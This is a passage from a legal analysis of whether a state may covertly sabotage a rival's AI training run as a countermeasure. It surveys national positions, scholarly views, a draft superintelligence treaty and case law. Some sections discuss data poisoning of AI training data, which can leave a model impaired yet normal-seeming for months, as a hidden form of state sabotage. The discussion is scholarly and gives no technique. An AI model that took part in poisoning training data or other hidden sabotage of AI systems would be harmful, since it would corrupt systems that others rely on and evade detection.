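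The table sets out the positions in *Countermeasures* that bear on the question, together with those of 2025.

| State and year | May it skip the demand? | May it skip notice in urgent cases? | May it skip notice for secrecy, without urgency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom (2018, 2021) | Yes, in some cases (2021) | Yes, under its wider exception | Yes, if necessary and proportionate |
| Costa Rica (2023) | Yes, if a demand would defeat the purpose | Yes, under its wider exception | Yes, if notice would defeat the purpose |
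| Norway (2021) | Unclear | Yes, under its wider exception | Yes, if notice might expose capabilities or spoil the effect |
| Israel (2020) | Not addressed | Yes | Yes, because the target may thwart the measure |
| Denmark (2023) | Possibly | Yes, if notice is not feasible | Possibly |
| United States (2021, 2023) | Yes, if urgent | Yes | Left open |
| Italy (2021) | Yes, if urgent | Yes | No such exception stated |
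| Switzerland (2021) | Yes, if urgent | Yes | No such exception stated |
| France (2019) | Unclear | Yes | No such exception stated |
| Netherlands (2019) | No exception stated | Yes | No such exception stated |
| Sweden (2022) | Not addressed | Yes | No such exception stated |
| Austria (2024) | No exception stated | Yes | No such exception stated |
| Czech Republic (2024) | No exception stated | Yes | No such exception stated |
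| Canada (2022) | Left to future practice | Accepts that exceptions exist | Left to future practice |
| Finland (2020) | Some adjustment may be needed | Some adjustment may be needed | Some adjustment may be needed |
| Colombia (2025) | No exception stated | No exception stated | No exception stated |
| Thailand, New Zealand, South Korea (2025) | None reported | None reported | None reported |

Dias counts five governments as willing to drop the demand in urgent cases. That description fits the United States, Switzerland and Italy, but the British and Costa Rican exceptions do not depend on urgency. A state that has time to make the demand and give notice, but wants to do neither, has clear support only from the United Kingdom and Costa Rica. Norway and Israel would excuse the missing notice, but neither has clearly said that the demand may also be dropped.

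### Deeks on special rules for cyberspace

Ashley Deeks, an American professor of international law, sees statements like these as the start of a separate body of law. Her *Defend Forward and Cyber Countermeasures* (2020) examines the Pentagon's strategy of disrupting hostile cyber activity at its source. She thinks that some of the traditional conditions, including attribution, proportionality and reversibility, carry over to cyberspace without much trouble, but that prior notice and an offer to negotiate do not, because they let the wrongdoer prepare for the response and evade it. She also notes that many of the operations that would prompt a countermeasure are intentional and hostile, so the government responsible hardly needs to be told that the victim objects.

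Deeks calls the emerging rules a *lex specialis*, a special rule that displaces the general one in its field. As evidence, she cites statements by Britain, France, the Netherlands and the Pentagon, and the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a non-binding study by independent experts, supported by NATO's cyber defence centre. Those experts thought a state could omit notice if it had to act immediately or if notice would make the countermeasure meaningless. Deeks suggests that this exception could become the norm, given the speed of cyber operations and how little public warnings have deterred Russia and China. But she concedes that states had not yet done or said enough for the new approach to become customary law.

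Deeks's own proposal is more open than the label suggests. In her example, an American official first announces publicly that the United States will take countermeasures against states that interfere with its elections. Russian military intelligence then corrupts the voter rolls in twenty North Carolina counties and keeps 20,000 people from voting. The United States responds without further warning by temporarily disabling a server that carries the Russian foreign ministry's communications. Shortly afterward, it tells Russia what it did and that it was a countermeasure. Otherwise, Deeks warns, Russia might mistake the operation for a separate violation of international law.

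She would therefore replace the private warning before the act with a general warning to everyone and a specific message afterwards, so the wrongdoer would still learn who acted and why. Her proposal does not cover an operation that the state that carried it out never admits, although she goes further than almost any government in relaxing the rule.

A special cyber rule is also hard to reconcile with some of the national positions. Wright's argument about sensitive capabilities applied to "any other arena", and Costa Rica did not limit its exception to cyber measures. If a state may skip notice whenever notice would defeat the measure's purpose, the same must be true of covert measures that involve no computers. That would change the general law of countermeasures, and governments would have to accept it as a change to the general law. Dias urges states to base their cyber positions on general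 international law and to consider the consequences for other fields, which few of these statements appear to do.

### A narrower exception that keeps the demand

Dias reaches a more limited exception without relying on any special rules. She thinks an injured state must normally give notice and offer to negotiate, but may skip both, whether or not the matter is urgent, if they would defeat the purpose of the countermeasure and the dispute can still be settled peacefully.

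She relies partly on the Air Services award of 1978. The arbitrators said that countermeasures should be accompanied by a genuine effort to resolve the dispute, and she finds nothing in the award to suggest that notice and an offer of talks must always come first. On her reading, a state can notify and offer to talk after it has acted. In her scheme, the responsible state will also have left a demand unanswered by then, which may show that it is unwilling to negotiate. She adds that a state can have good reason to act before talking even when nothing is urgent. After a genocide or serious environmental harm, for example, the damage may already be done, yet the responsible state may refuse to negotiate about reparation until it comes under pressure.

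The condition about peaceful settlement rules out permanent denial in most cases, because two governments can hardly settle a dispute that one of them does not know exists. Costa Rica's exception has no equivalent condition, although it also rests on the idea that notice should not defeat the measure.

But A must still make the demand, which tells B that its secret is out. The exception excuses A only from announcing that it has decided to act, so it is of little help to a state that wants to hide its discovery of a secret project. It is more useful to a state whose opponent already knows about the complaint and does not expect a response, such as a government that has protested for years about repeated intrusions.

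### Whether the statements amount to custom

Most governments have not published a position. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted 32 countries that had done so by June 2025, along with regional organisations such as the European Union and the African Union. The Asan Institute, a South Korean think tank, counts about 40. The United Nations has 193 members, so at least 150 have issued nothing of their own. Even among the 26 governments quoted in *Countermeasures*, ten, including Germany, Japan, Australia and Russia, discuss countermeasures without mentioning a demand or notice.

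States that have stayed silent do not necessarily agree. Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026), in *International law*, describe how governments divided in the UN talks on cyber security between 2021 and 2025. One group, including Israel, Japan and the EU states, held that existing law was sufficient. Another, including Russia, China, Iran, Cuba and Pakistan, wanted new binding rules to fill gaps. A government that thinks existing law has gaps is unlikely to accept that the law has meanwhile gained an exception for covert operations.

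Fewer than six states clearly accept the need for secrecy, without urgency, as a reason to skip notice, so the view is still far from established. It has less clear support than the view that states not themselves injured may take countermeasures in cyberspace. Delerue, in *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (2025), found that eleven states had spoken on that question since 2019, each taking a different position, and that only six clearly supported some form of such measures.

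Custom also requires states to generally act on their statements. The Asan Institute describes the national positions as declaratory, with no guarantee that states will follow them. The US Department of Defense admits that outsiders can rarely observe what states do in cyberspace. There is therefore little public evidence of practice, and a rule that permits hidden acts would produce even less.

The case for skipping notice is stronger than the case for skipping the demand, because the two requirements do not have the same standing in customary law. More than a dozen governments denied during the drafting that Article 52(1)(b) was already law. The United States said that, apart from necessity and proportionality, customary law did not support the proposed conditions. If those governments were right, a state that skips notice breaks no customary rule and does not have to prove that a new exception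 has arisen, so the silence of many other states does little to weaken its case.

The demand requirement has much firmer support than the notice requirement, both in the drafting debates and from the ICJ, which listed the demand among the conditions for a lawful countermeasure in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*. A state that skips the demand would have to show that the law has changed, and the two governments that would drop it even without urgency are far too few to show this. A state can argue today that secrecy excuses a missing notice, but the claim that secrecy alone excuses a missing demand is still a proposal.

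### What the view would excuse in the example

Suppose A ruins the run on day 61 without contacting B, and later has to defend itself. Wright's 2018 speech would not help A, because B's breach was not a cyber intrusion. The 2021 British statement would help, because A's operation depended on a covert capability. Costa Rica's position would also help if A could show that a demand would have let B save the run. The American, Italian and Swiss positions would help only if the matter was urgent, which is a separate question.

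Under the British test, A would also have to show that its silence was necessary to induce B to comply. B would point out that A could have frozen assets or suspended a trade concession, either of which would have worked even after a warning. A could answer that neither was likely to stop the run within 40 days. That is a fair answer about speed, but it does not explain how B was supposed to respond to pressure from a state that never identified itself.

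A would have the strongest case if B had itself published the flexible view, because B could hardly complain of a practice it had claimed for itself. If B has said nothing, or has sided with the states that want stricter rules, a British or Costa Rican statement is only evidence of that state's own view. Relying on the exception would also make it harder for A to object when B next acts against it without warning.

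A could keep some secrecy and have a better defence. Under Dias's proposed test, it could send B a demand on day 60, wait for a refusal, act without announcing its decision, and then immediately identify itself and offer to talk. Under Deeks's recommended approach, it could skip the demand, but only if it had publicly announced beforehand that it would answer such breaches with countermeasures, and it would have to contact B soon after the operation. A's plan to say nothing before the operation and deny it afterwards would not meet either set of conditions.

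None of these governments has waived the limits on the damage a countermeasure may do. Britain requires a countermeasure to be commensurate with the injury. Switzerland says that countermeasures must be proportional "whatever the circumstances", in the same passage that allows for immediate action. The US Department of Defense wants them to be reversible to the extent possible, and Denmark agrees, though it admits that it is unclear what reversibility means in a cyber context. Deeks thinks a state should prefer a reversible measure when one is feasible. Even if A persuaded a court that it could act without warning, it would still have to justify destroying some $600 million worth of B's computation.

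## The views that put the general conditions aside

The strict and flexible views both assume that A's operation would breach an obligation to B and so need an excuse. If the operation breached nothing, A could treat it like retorsion and ignore Articles 49 to 53. Two American legal scholars have defended a version of this position on the sabotage of AI development. Some governments, by contrast, object to countermeasures in cyberspace or doubt that customary law establishes when countermeasures are lawful, which could leave A without an excuse however carefully it behaved. States can also agree on their own conditions, as researchers have proposed in a draft treaty against superintelligence.

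### Sabotage that breaks no rule

In *"Attacking" Big Data*, Corn and Jensen (2023) asked whether the United States could lawfully sabotage the data that China uses to develop AI. Their main example is data poisoning, which means corrupting training data so that a model learns the wrong things. They argue only that international law would not always rule out such operations, and do not advocate them. Gary Corn directs a programme on technology and security law at American University, and Eric Jensen teaches law at Brigham Young University. They published a summary of their argument as the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*.

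They start with the ban on force, which they think data poisoning is unlikely to breach. They accept that some cyber sabotage could breach it, and note that many lawyers say Stuxnet, the malicious software that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, did so, although no state has asserted this. In their view, most cyber operations, even disruptive ones, are not serious enough to count as force, so a state need not justify them as self-defence.

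The rule against intervention is a more serious obstacle. The ICJ has described a prohibited intervention as coercion aimed at a state's *domaine réservé*, the matters that international law leaves each state free to decide. Corn and Jensen argue that corrupting data is not coercive in itself, and that coercion depends on the outcome the saboteur intends. If the United States meant to dictate China's actions or deprive it of a protected prerogative, the operation might be coercive. They would judge each case separately, looking at where the data came from and how much it matters to AI development, and they admit that there is little relevant state practice.

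They find that, like espionage, cyber sabotage is not illegal as such under any rule. They conclude that a carefully designed operation might slow China's progress without breaking international law. A state that accepted this conclusion would need neither a prior wrong by its rival nor a treaty to justify such an operation.

Corn and Jensen also ask whether China's AI research could itself justify a response. They think the research is extremely unlikely to amount to an imminent armed attack, which excludes self-defence. In most cases it is not a prohibited intervention either, so the United States would usually have no wrongful act to answer with countermeasures. This makes their argument risky to rely on. If a court decided that the sabotage did break a rule, the saboteur could not justify it as a countermeasure, because its rival had done nothing wrong.

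State A wants to stop B's government from finishing a model, which looks like coercion on Corn and Jensen's test. But B agreed to a treaty cap on the size of training runs, which it has since broken, so A can argue that the run's size is no longer for B alone to decide. Without the treaty, A would lose both that argument and its right to take countermeasures. The claim that sabotage is not intervention is therefore weaker in the ordinary case, where a rival is training a model that no rule forbids.

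The argument also depends on the sabotage being precise. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) reports on a November 2025 workshop of legal and technical experts. The participants, who were discussing warfare, agreed that the effects of sabotaging an adversary's AI system could be hard to foresee. They also warned that poisoned data can affect other systems that rely on the model's output, and that sabotage may go unnoticed for a long time. A saboteur who intends only a modest delay might therefore cause damage that crosses a legal threshold, possibly in a third country.

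### Whether the intrusion itself is a breach

Corn and Jensen's conclusion holds only if respect for another state's sovereignty does not forbid the operation. Governments disagree about whether it does. Masahiro Kurosaki, a professor of international law in Japan who has advised its government, divides them into three camps in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026).

France and the African Union, which has 55 member states, hold that a state violates another's sovereignty whenever it enters computer systems on the other's territory without authorisation, even if it does no damage. Austria took a similar position in 2024 and applied it to industrial espionage. On this view, A would breach B's sovereignty as soon as it entered the laboratory's network. If A had discovered the run by hacking, it would have committed a wrongful act before it sent any demand.

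Most Western states accept that sovereignty is a binding rule but, following the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, find a breach only where an operation causes physical damage, a loss of functionality or interference with inherently governmental functions. Britain does not accept that customary law contains a separate rule of sovereignty in cyberspace, and relies on the rule against intervention instead. The United States has avoided taking a clear position. Kurosaki attributes the British and American positions largely to a wish to protect their own intelligence operations.

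Kurosaki explains that hidden data poisoning is difficult to fit into the effects-based approach. It causes no physical damage, and a poisoned model may behave normally for months or years. The model is arguably impaired from the start, but nobody can demonstrate this until the impairment appears. He thinks Britain's approach does not cover poisoning either, because covertly manipulating data does not take away a government's freedom to choose its policy. Kurosaki, Corn and Jensen therefore agree that existing rules may miss this kind of sabotage, although Kurosaki regards the gap as a problem.

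An operation that ruins B's run on day 61 is easier to classify. A could argue that B's machines still work and that only data was lost. But B would have a good case for a loss of functionality, because a system built to train a model had stopped doing so and B had lost $600 million of computation. A would probably be in breach under the views of both the African Union and most Western states, and would need an excuse. A's best argument that there was no breach is the British position, but it would still have to show that stopping a government project was not intervention.

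The argument also weakens the legal position of any government that adopts it. If poisoning a rival's training data is lawful, the rival may do the same in return, and the government cannot take countermeasures because it has suffered no wrong. Kurosaki's example is a trial that Britain hosted in April 2023, in which British, American and Australian drones worked together and their operators retrained the AI models in flight. If an adversary had corrupted the data, Britain would have had no clear basis for calling this a violation of sovereignty or for taking countermeasures. It could have answered with retorsion, or pleaded necessity, which requires a grave and imminent peril.

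Kurosaki thinks customary law is moving towards the African Union's view, and that governments will find the protection this view offers more attractive as they come to treat their AI models as national assets. He points out that the United States has restricted exports of model weights on security grounds. But this evidence is indirect, and two of the leading cyber powers still do not support the African Union's view. He acknowledges that custom does not form by majority vote.

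Covert practice does little to support the argument that such sabotage is lawful. As Kurosaki explains the *Nicaragua* judgment, the ICJ held that breaches alone do not weaken a customary rule, but that openly claiming a right to act that way can. China denied stealing American personnel records and Russia denied the SolarWinds intrusion, so neither challenged the rule. If A also denied its operation, the operation would add nothing to the argument for lawfulness.

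### Governments that object to cyber countermeasures

In June 2017 a UN group of governmental experts on information security failed to agree on its report. According to the European Society of International Law's *The Codification of the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations*, the dispute was about paragraph 34 of the draft, which dealt with countermeasures, self-defence and humanitarian law. Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017) reports that Cuba, Russia and China were among the states that rejected the text. The draft mentioned a right to respond to internationally wrongful acts, which Just Security calls "a veiled reference to countermeasures".

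China gave its reasons that October in the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament and security (*First Committee 20th meeting*, 2017). Its representative, Wang Qun, said that states should discuss international law in a way that keeps the peace and "avoid introducing force deterrence and countermeasures in cyberspace". He wanted to prevent an arms race and reduce the risk of conflict. Russia's representative said that Western governments were ignoring how hard it is to identify an attacker and seeking legal cover for forceful action.

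Germany's representative replied that "cyberspace" is a misleading metaphor. He argued that if one state shuts down another's power plant by computer, the act takes place on the territory of two countries whose relations international law already governs. He accepted that attribution can be technically difficult, but denied that this was a special legal problem. His reply answers the claim that existing law does not cover cyberspace, but not the fear that governments will accuse the wrong state or use a false accusation as a pretext.

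Chen and colleagues report that in 2001 China had accepted countermeasures in general as legitimate if they came with restrictions to prevent abuse. They also explain why China has become less hostile to cyber countermeasures. Its law against foreign sanctions allows it to freeze property and ban transactions, and some of these measures may conflict with its trade obligations, so it may need the doctrine of countermeasures to justify them.

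The Chinese experts in that group call for equal safeguards online. They compare cyber countermeasures with electronic signatures, which the law should treat like handwritten ones only if they identify the signer equally well. They cannot yet say whether cyber countermeasures can meet an equivalent standard, because governments are still debating how the restrictions apply. The comparison is a difficulty for A because the restrictions lose much of their practical effect when an operation is hidden.

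Cuba's objection is broader. In June 2019 Cuba told a UN meeting that it opposed legitimising "unilateral punitive actions of force" by states claiming to be the victims of unverified cyber operations. The ILC Articles already rule out punishment and force, so this statement alone would not exclude a lawful countermeasure. But in a working paper for the UN talks of 2019 to 2021, Cuba asked the negotiators to address countermeasures with a view to "counteracting their harmful effect", and proposed rules to prevent unilateral measures. It argued that attackers can use hijacked devices in other countries, which makes the true source of an attack hard to establish.

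In a 2021 statement reproduced in *Countermeasures*, Brazil said that states disagree about whether there is enough practice, accepted as law, to establish either the legality of countermeasures or their requirements. It also urged caution in cyberspace, because states differ in their ability to trace attacks, attackers can pose as someone else, and fast exchanges may escalate into physical conflict. Brazil called for further discussion of the legality of countermeasures, with priority for peaceful settlement, but did not reject them outright.

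If China's 2017 position were the law, A could not use any cyber operation as a countermeasure, but it could still freeze B's assets or suspend a trade concession. If custom did not recognise countermeasures, A would also lose those options wherever they breached an obligation to B. It would be left with retorsion, negotiation, any available court and the Security Council. Under either view, warning B and using a reversible method would not make the operation lawful.

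Brazil's doubt could also be used to give states more freedom to act, which is plainly not what Brazil wants. A government might accept that custom permits countermeasures but deny that it contains all the Commission's conditions, as the United States did during the drafting. Brazil's case is stronger against particular conditions, such as the offer to negotiate, than against countermeasures as a whole, which tribunals have repeatedly treated as a possible excuse.

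The objectors have not persuaded other governments to exclude countermeasures from cyberspace, but they have helped keep the details unsettled. According to EU Cyber Direct, a European research initiative, China maintains that exactly how state responsibility applies in cyberspace remains unclear without an international consensus. Gronke and Steinbrecher write that, in the UN talks that ended in 2025, Brazil stood between the states that relied on existing law and those that wanted a new treaty. Brazil saw the two approaches as compatible, since discussing the present rules could lead to new ones.

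### A treaty with its own conditions

Under Article 55, the general articles do not apply where special rules of international law govern the same matter. Two states could therefore agree that either may disable the other's oversized training runs without a prior demand. They could also agree to stricter conditions, or rule out countermeasures and send every dispute to a court.

The most detailed model agreement for AI is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of their estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model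 released in 2025. They concede that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt such an agreement.

Article XII of their draft provides for "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Its conditions for these actions differ from those for countermeasures in the ILC Articles on almost every point.

| Question | ILC Articles | Article XII of the draft |
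|---|---|---|
| What must have happened? | An actual breach | Credible evidence of work aimed at superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or of an imminent intention to do such work |
| Who may act? | The injured state | Any party |
| Against whom? | The responsible state | Any state or other actor, including non-parties |
| What must come first? | A demand, notice and an offer to negotiate, with an exception for urgent cases | Other approaches, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council, except in emergencies and time-sensitive situations |
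| Must the state identify itself? | Yes, when it gives notice | Yes, in a public statement at the start or "as soon as security permits" |
| How much damage may it do? | Damage commensurate with the injury, using reversible measures as far as possible | What is necessary and proportionate to prevent the activity, with no reversibility requirement |
| May it use force? | No | Yes, as a last resort |
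| When must it stop? | When the responsible state has complied | When the coalition certifies that the activity has ceased, the equipment is surrendered or destroyed, or the acting state decides that the threat is over |

The public statement must explain the purpose of the action, identify the targets and set out the conditions for ending it. Parties must also limit harm to civilians where practical, and may not use Protective Actions as a pretext for seizing territory or changing a government. In return, the other parties promise not to retaliate against an action that meets the requirements. If the target is also a party, this promise would remove its right to take countermeasures in response.

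Allowing any party to act goes well beyond the existing support for countermeasures by states that are not injured. In cyberspace, Delerue found clear support for some form of such countermeasures only from Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, Estonia, Ireland and Poland. To address this, Scher and colleagues' draft has the parties recognise that superintelligence anywhere would threaten all of them. States may agree to that among themselves, and may waive notice or accept sabotage below the level of force. Article 55 supports this part of the draft best.

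The ban on force is different because it is in the UN Charter, which prevails over other treaties, and lawyers generally regard its core as a peremptory norm. A treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm is void. Scher and colleagues invoke the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the Charter, rather than Article 55 of the ILC Articles, and argue that the speed and scale of the danger may require pre-emptive action. But that right depends on an armed attack, and the parties cannot make building a dangerous system an armed attack by calling it one in a treaty.

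Consent offers a better argument. A state may lawfully use force on another's territory if the other state consents, and a government that joined the agreement would arguably have consented in advance. But a clause written years before the strike is a weak basis for bombing a country whose government objects, as it almost certainly would. That government might deny that it had broken the agreement or that the strike was necessary, and the draft lets the attacker judge both questions first.

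Consent cannot justify sabotage against a state that never joined the treaty. A treaty cannot take away the rights of outsiders, and an outsider that ignores the cap has not broken a promise to observe it. The parties would have to justify even non-forcible sabotage under the general law. The draft also allows Protective Actions against a state that has withdrawn after giving twelve months' notice. Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions imposed on North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the Security Council imposed those under its own Charter powers. Their other precedents include the American and Israeli air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These show that states sometimes act, but not that a treaty could authorise them to.

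The draft has some safeguards against error. Under Article XI, a party may raise a concern with another, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. Scher and colleagues hope this is quick enough for states to wait for a ruling before they act, but the text does not oblige them to wait. An Executive Council reviews each Protective Action and can respond if it finds the action unnecessary or disproportionate. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so if one sabotaged the other, both would take part in the review.

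Suppose A and B had included Article XII in their treaty. A would need credible evidence that B's run was aimed at superintelligence, since exceeding the cap would not be enough. With 40 days left, A could argue that the matter was too pressing to try sanctions first. It could then sabotage the run without a prior demand, and B would have accepted that possibility when it signed. A might delay its public statement to protect a sensitive method, but it could not deny the operation indefinitely and would eventually have to tell B what it had done and why.

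## Whether a hidden act can induce a state to comply

Article XII of the draft treaty would eventually require A to admit the sabotage. The ILC Articles do not expressly require a state to admit to a countermeasure, and the flexible view would excuse A from much of what Article 52 requires it to say beforehand. Article 49(1) is a separate obstacle because it allows countermeasures only "in order to induce" the responsible state to comply. If B's engineers decide that a hardware fault stopped their run, the sabotage gives B no new reason to respect the cap.

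The rule that countermeasures may only aim to induce compliance is much less contested than the duty to give notice. Canada's national position, published online by NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE), rules out retaliation and allows countermeasures only for that purpose. Dias finds general agreement that countermeasures may not punish, but adds that it can be hard in practice to tell retaliation from an attempt to restore legality.

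### What A might hide from B

A could hide its plan, its method, its authorship, or the fact that anyone acted. Secrecy from the public matters little here, because B is the only state A has to persuade.

The international lawyer Federica Paddeu describes a countermeasure as a combination of stick and carrot in *Transferring Russian Assets to Compensate Ukraine*, a Just Security article on proposals to give Ukraine some of the Russian state assets frozen abroad. The measure imposes a burden on a state that continues its breach, and the burden can be lifted if the state complies. For the stick or the carrot to work, the responsible government presumably has to connect the burden with its own breach and believe that compliance will bring relief.

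A secret plan can still induce a state to comply, because it stays secret only until the operation. Suppose A stops the run on day 61 and contacts B on day 62. A says that it acted because of the cap and will leave the laboratory alone once B abandons the run and makes reparation, so B can make an informed choice about whether to comply.

A could also admit the operation without explaining how it worked. B can understand that A stopped its run because it was too large without knowing how A reached the machines. Canada's position is that a state taking countermeasures need not provide detailed information, which suits a government that wants to protect its intelligence sources. But if A's operation is still blocking the computers, A has to say enough for B to believe that A can lift the block.

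Hiding the saboteur's identity weakens the inducement more. Suppose B finds clear signs of sabotage but no culprit. The treaty has only two parties, so B would suspect A at once, and the suspicion might frighten it into stopping the run. An anonymous message telling B to respect the cap would make the reason clearer. B would therefore be under some pressure to comply, but it would not know who could promise to end the sabotage if it stopped the run, and it could not offer reparation or ask for more time without knowing whom to approach. B may also have other rivals who want its model to fail whatever its size, so it might guess wrong and retaliate against a state that did nothing.

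If A publicly denies the act but privately tells B the truth, B knows who acted and what would satisfy A, so the pressure works much as it would if A had acted openly.

If A hides the act itself, the act puts no pressure on B to comply. B treats the loss as an engineering problem, looks for the fault, loads its latest checkpoint and continues the breach. If the damage is subtle enough, B may even believe that the run succeeded.

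A might answer that unexplained failures can also change behaviour, since a laboratory whose largest runs keep failing may settle for smaller ones that happen to fall below the cap. But B would think a fault in its equipment had made large runs expensive, and would not know that the failures were a response to its breach. It would therefore exceed the cap again as soon as it thought it had fixed the fault, and would offer A no reparation for the breach it had already committed.

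### Stopping the breach directly

A's best reply is that its operation stops a run that B has a duty to stop, so A does not need to change B's mind. Lawyers call this direct action because the injured state brings about the result itself instead of pressing the responsible state to do so.

Dias thinks that direct action can count as inducement, and that it is sometimes the only way to get a state to comply. Her examples include a "hack back", in which the injured state remotely disables the systems that an unlawful cyber operation comes from. She argues that "to induce" can naturally include obtaining or securing compliance, and points out that several governments used such words when commenting on the Commission's drafts. In her view, countermeasures are coercive anyway, and it makes little difference whether the coercion is direct or indirect. The two can also be hard to separate, since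 an asset freeze may both put pressure on a government and stop it from using those assets to continue the wrong.

Some national positions use language that helps her. Australia's 2020 statement, also published by CCDCOE, describes countermeasures as meant to "secure cessation of, or reparation for" the other state's unlawful conduct. Austria's 2024 statement refers to compelling the responsible state. Older support comes from the *Naulilaa* arbitrators, whom *The Law Applicable to Countermeasures against Low-Intensity Cyber Operations* (Tsagourias, 2015) quotes as saying that reprisals aim to "impose" reparation or a return to legality on the offender.

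Paddeu accepts that history but thinks the law has since changed. Reprisals used to serve several purposes, including pressure, punishment and the direct enforcement of a claim. For centuries, the usual reprisal was to seize the wrongdoer's property to satisfy a debt. The Commission considered these purposes in its early work but kept only inducement in the final articles, because it wanted to avoid punishment, prevent abuse by states judging their own cases and keep disputes from getting worse. Paddeu notes that the Commission's members never fully resolved their disagreement about this, but that governments supported the choice then and have followed it since.

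Paddeu's main objection to direct action is based on the wording of Article 49(1). In English one can induce someone to do something, which means giving them reasons, or induce a result, as a doctor induces labour. Article 49(1) uses the verb in the first sense, because its object is "that State". The ICJ's judgment in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* supports this reading, because where the English text has "induce" the French has *inciter*, to encourage or incite. Paddeu concludes that an injured state may not perform the responsible state's duty in its place.

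A World Trade Organization panel drew a similar distinction in 2005, in a case about the same Mexican tax that later came before investment tribunals. Mexico had relied on a treaty exception for measures needed "to secure compliance" with certain laws. The panel took those words to mean enforcement, and remarked that the ILC Articles refer to inducing a state, not to enforcing anything. This remark counts against Dias's suggestion that inducing compliance and securing it are the same, but it does not settle what Article 49 means, because the panel was interpreting a trade agreement.

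Paddeu has the better textual argument. Article 53 also supports her, since it ends a countermeasure once the responsible state "has complied", and B does not comply with anything when A wrecks its training run. Dias is more convincing about mixed measures, which block the wrong and put pressure on the wrongdoer. A hack back can do both if the attacker realises why its servers stopped working, but an operation that B mistakes for an accident can only block the wrong. Dias herself accepts direct action only if it seeks to induce compliance and meets all the other conditions.

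Even on the most generous reading of "induce", a hidden operation may not end the breach. B does not know that anyone objects to the run, so it will probably restart it. A would then have to keep sabotaging the run or do irreparable damage, which the Commission regarded as a possible sign of punishment. A could say that destroying the oversized model achieved reparation by restoring the situation before the breach, but A would then have carried out B's duty for it, which Paddeu says an injured state may not do.

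The argument for direct action might justify stopping the run without B's cooperation, but it does not justify staying hidden afterwards, because A could still tell B the next day. In the conclusion to her Chatham House paper, Dias acknowledges that covert reactions do not fit easily with the traditional idea of countermeasures as formal, public-facing measures, but she finds that the same conditions apply to them.

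### How tribunals have tested a state's purpose

A government can always claim afterwards that it was trying to induce compliance. In two rulings, judges were sceptical of such a claim when little evidence from the time supported it.

*Archer Daniels Midland v Mexico*, a 2007 investment case, concerned a 20 per cent tax on soft drinks that contained any sweetener other than cane sugar. The tax was in force from 2002 to 2006 and hurt American investors who made corn syrup in Mexico. Mexico said it had imposed the tax to make the United States honour its promises on access for Mexican sugar and take part in settling the dispute over that access.

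In the award, published by ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre, the tribunal rejected this explanation on the evidence. The tax law did not present the tax as a countermeasure. The legislature's documents referred briefly to the sugar dispute once and never mentioned countermeasures. Mexico's Supreme Court had found that Congress wanted to protect the domestic sugar industry, and the economy minister had said that the law violated the North American Free Trade Agreement. Mexico had also just lost a series of cases over its earlier duties on corn syrup, which suggested that the tax was a replacement for those duties.

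The arbitrators stressed that this was a finding of fact about Mexico's intent. They accepted that a state might aim both to protect an industry and to induce compliance, but said they would then expect "substantial evidence supporting inducement" from the time the state adopted the measure.

The ICJ dealt with a similar claim in *Application of the Interim Accord* (2011). Greece and what is now North Macedonia had agreed in 1995 on how to conduct relations while they negotiated over the latter's name. In 2008 Greece objected to North Macedonia's admission to NATO, and the Court held that this broke the agreement. Greece argued in the alternative that its objection was a proportionate countermeasure against earlier breaches by North Macedonia.

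The Court found only one such breach. In 2004 an army regiment used a symbol that the agreement prohibited, and the use stopped that year after Greece complained. In paragraph 164 the Court said it was not persuaded that Greece had objected in 2008 to end the use of the symbol, which had stopped four years earlier. It therefore rejected the defence and did not consider the other arguments about countermeasures.

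Bruno Simma went further in the *Separate opinion of Judge Simma* (2011). He was convinced that nobody in charge in Athens had thought of the objection as a countermeasure at the time, and that Greece's lawyers had devised that justification later, for the trial. He saw the objection as a political attempt to force the neighbour to give way over its name.

Mexico and Greece both acted openly, Mexico by imposing a tax and Greece by objecting at a summit, but both failed to prove their purpose. State A would find this harder because its operation was hidden. If it denied the operation throughout, it could hardly prove why it had carried it out. It could plead in the alternative, as Greece did, that it was not responsible but that the operation would have been lawful if it had been responsible. A court would then want evidence of A's purpose from the time of the operation.

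A secret legal memorandum written on day 59 might provide some evidence of what A intended. The arbitrators in the Mexican case looked for evidence of the state's intention, and did not say that the other state must have seen it. But A would have to explain in the memorandum how the operation was supposed to influence B. If the memorandum recorded a decision that B must never learn of the operation, it would be evidence against A.

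B would also argue that A acted for its own benefit. If A is developing powerful models, sabotaging B's laboratory gives A a commercial and military advantage, much as the tax helped Mexican sugar growers. That motive would not defeat A's defence if A also wanted B to comply, but A would need good evidence that it did, and a hidden operation leaves very little.

Until day 100, A can say that it is trying to end a continuing breach. After the run ends, an operation against the completed model cannot have that purpose, so A would have to show that it was seeking reparation. The Commission expressly allowed countermeasures to obtain reparation after a wrong has ended, because a state could otherwise avoid them by stopping the wrong. But B can hardly offer reparation if nobody has asked for it.

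### Ending a measure that A denies

Article 52(3) requires a state to suspend a countermeasure "without undue delay" once the wrong has ceased and the dispute is before a court or tribunal that can make binding decisions. This wording leaves a little time for practical arrangements. The tribunal must already exist, so an agreement to appoint arbitrators is not enough, and proceedings before the Security Council do not count.

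The Commission required suspension because an injured state in court can ask the judges for provisional measures, which are temporary orders to protect its rights, and no longer needs to protect them itself. If the responsible state then refuses to appear or ignores the judges' orders, Article 52(4) allows the countermeasures to resume.

Termination under Article 53 is permanent and depends on full compliance, as the WTO's Appellate Body held in the 2008 *Hormones* dispute. The United States and Canada had suspended trade concessions because of a European ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The European Communities said new legislation had cured the breach and argued that Article 52(3) supported lifting the suspension. The Appellate Body rejected that argument and relied on Article 53.

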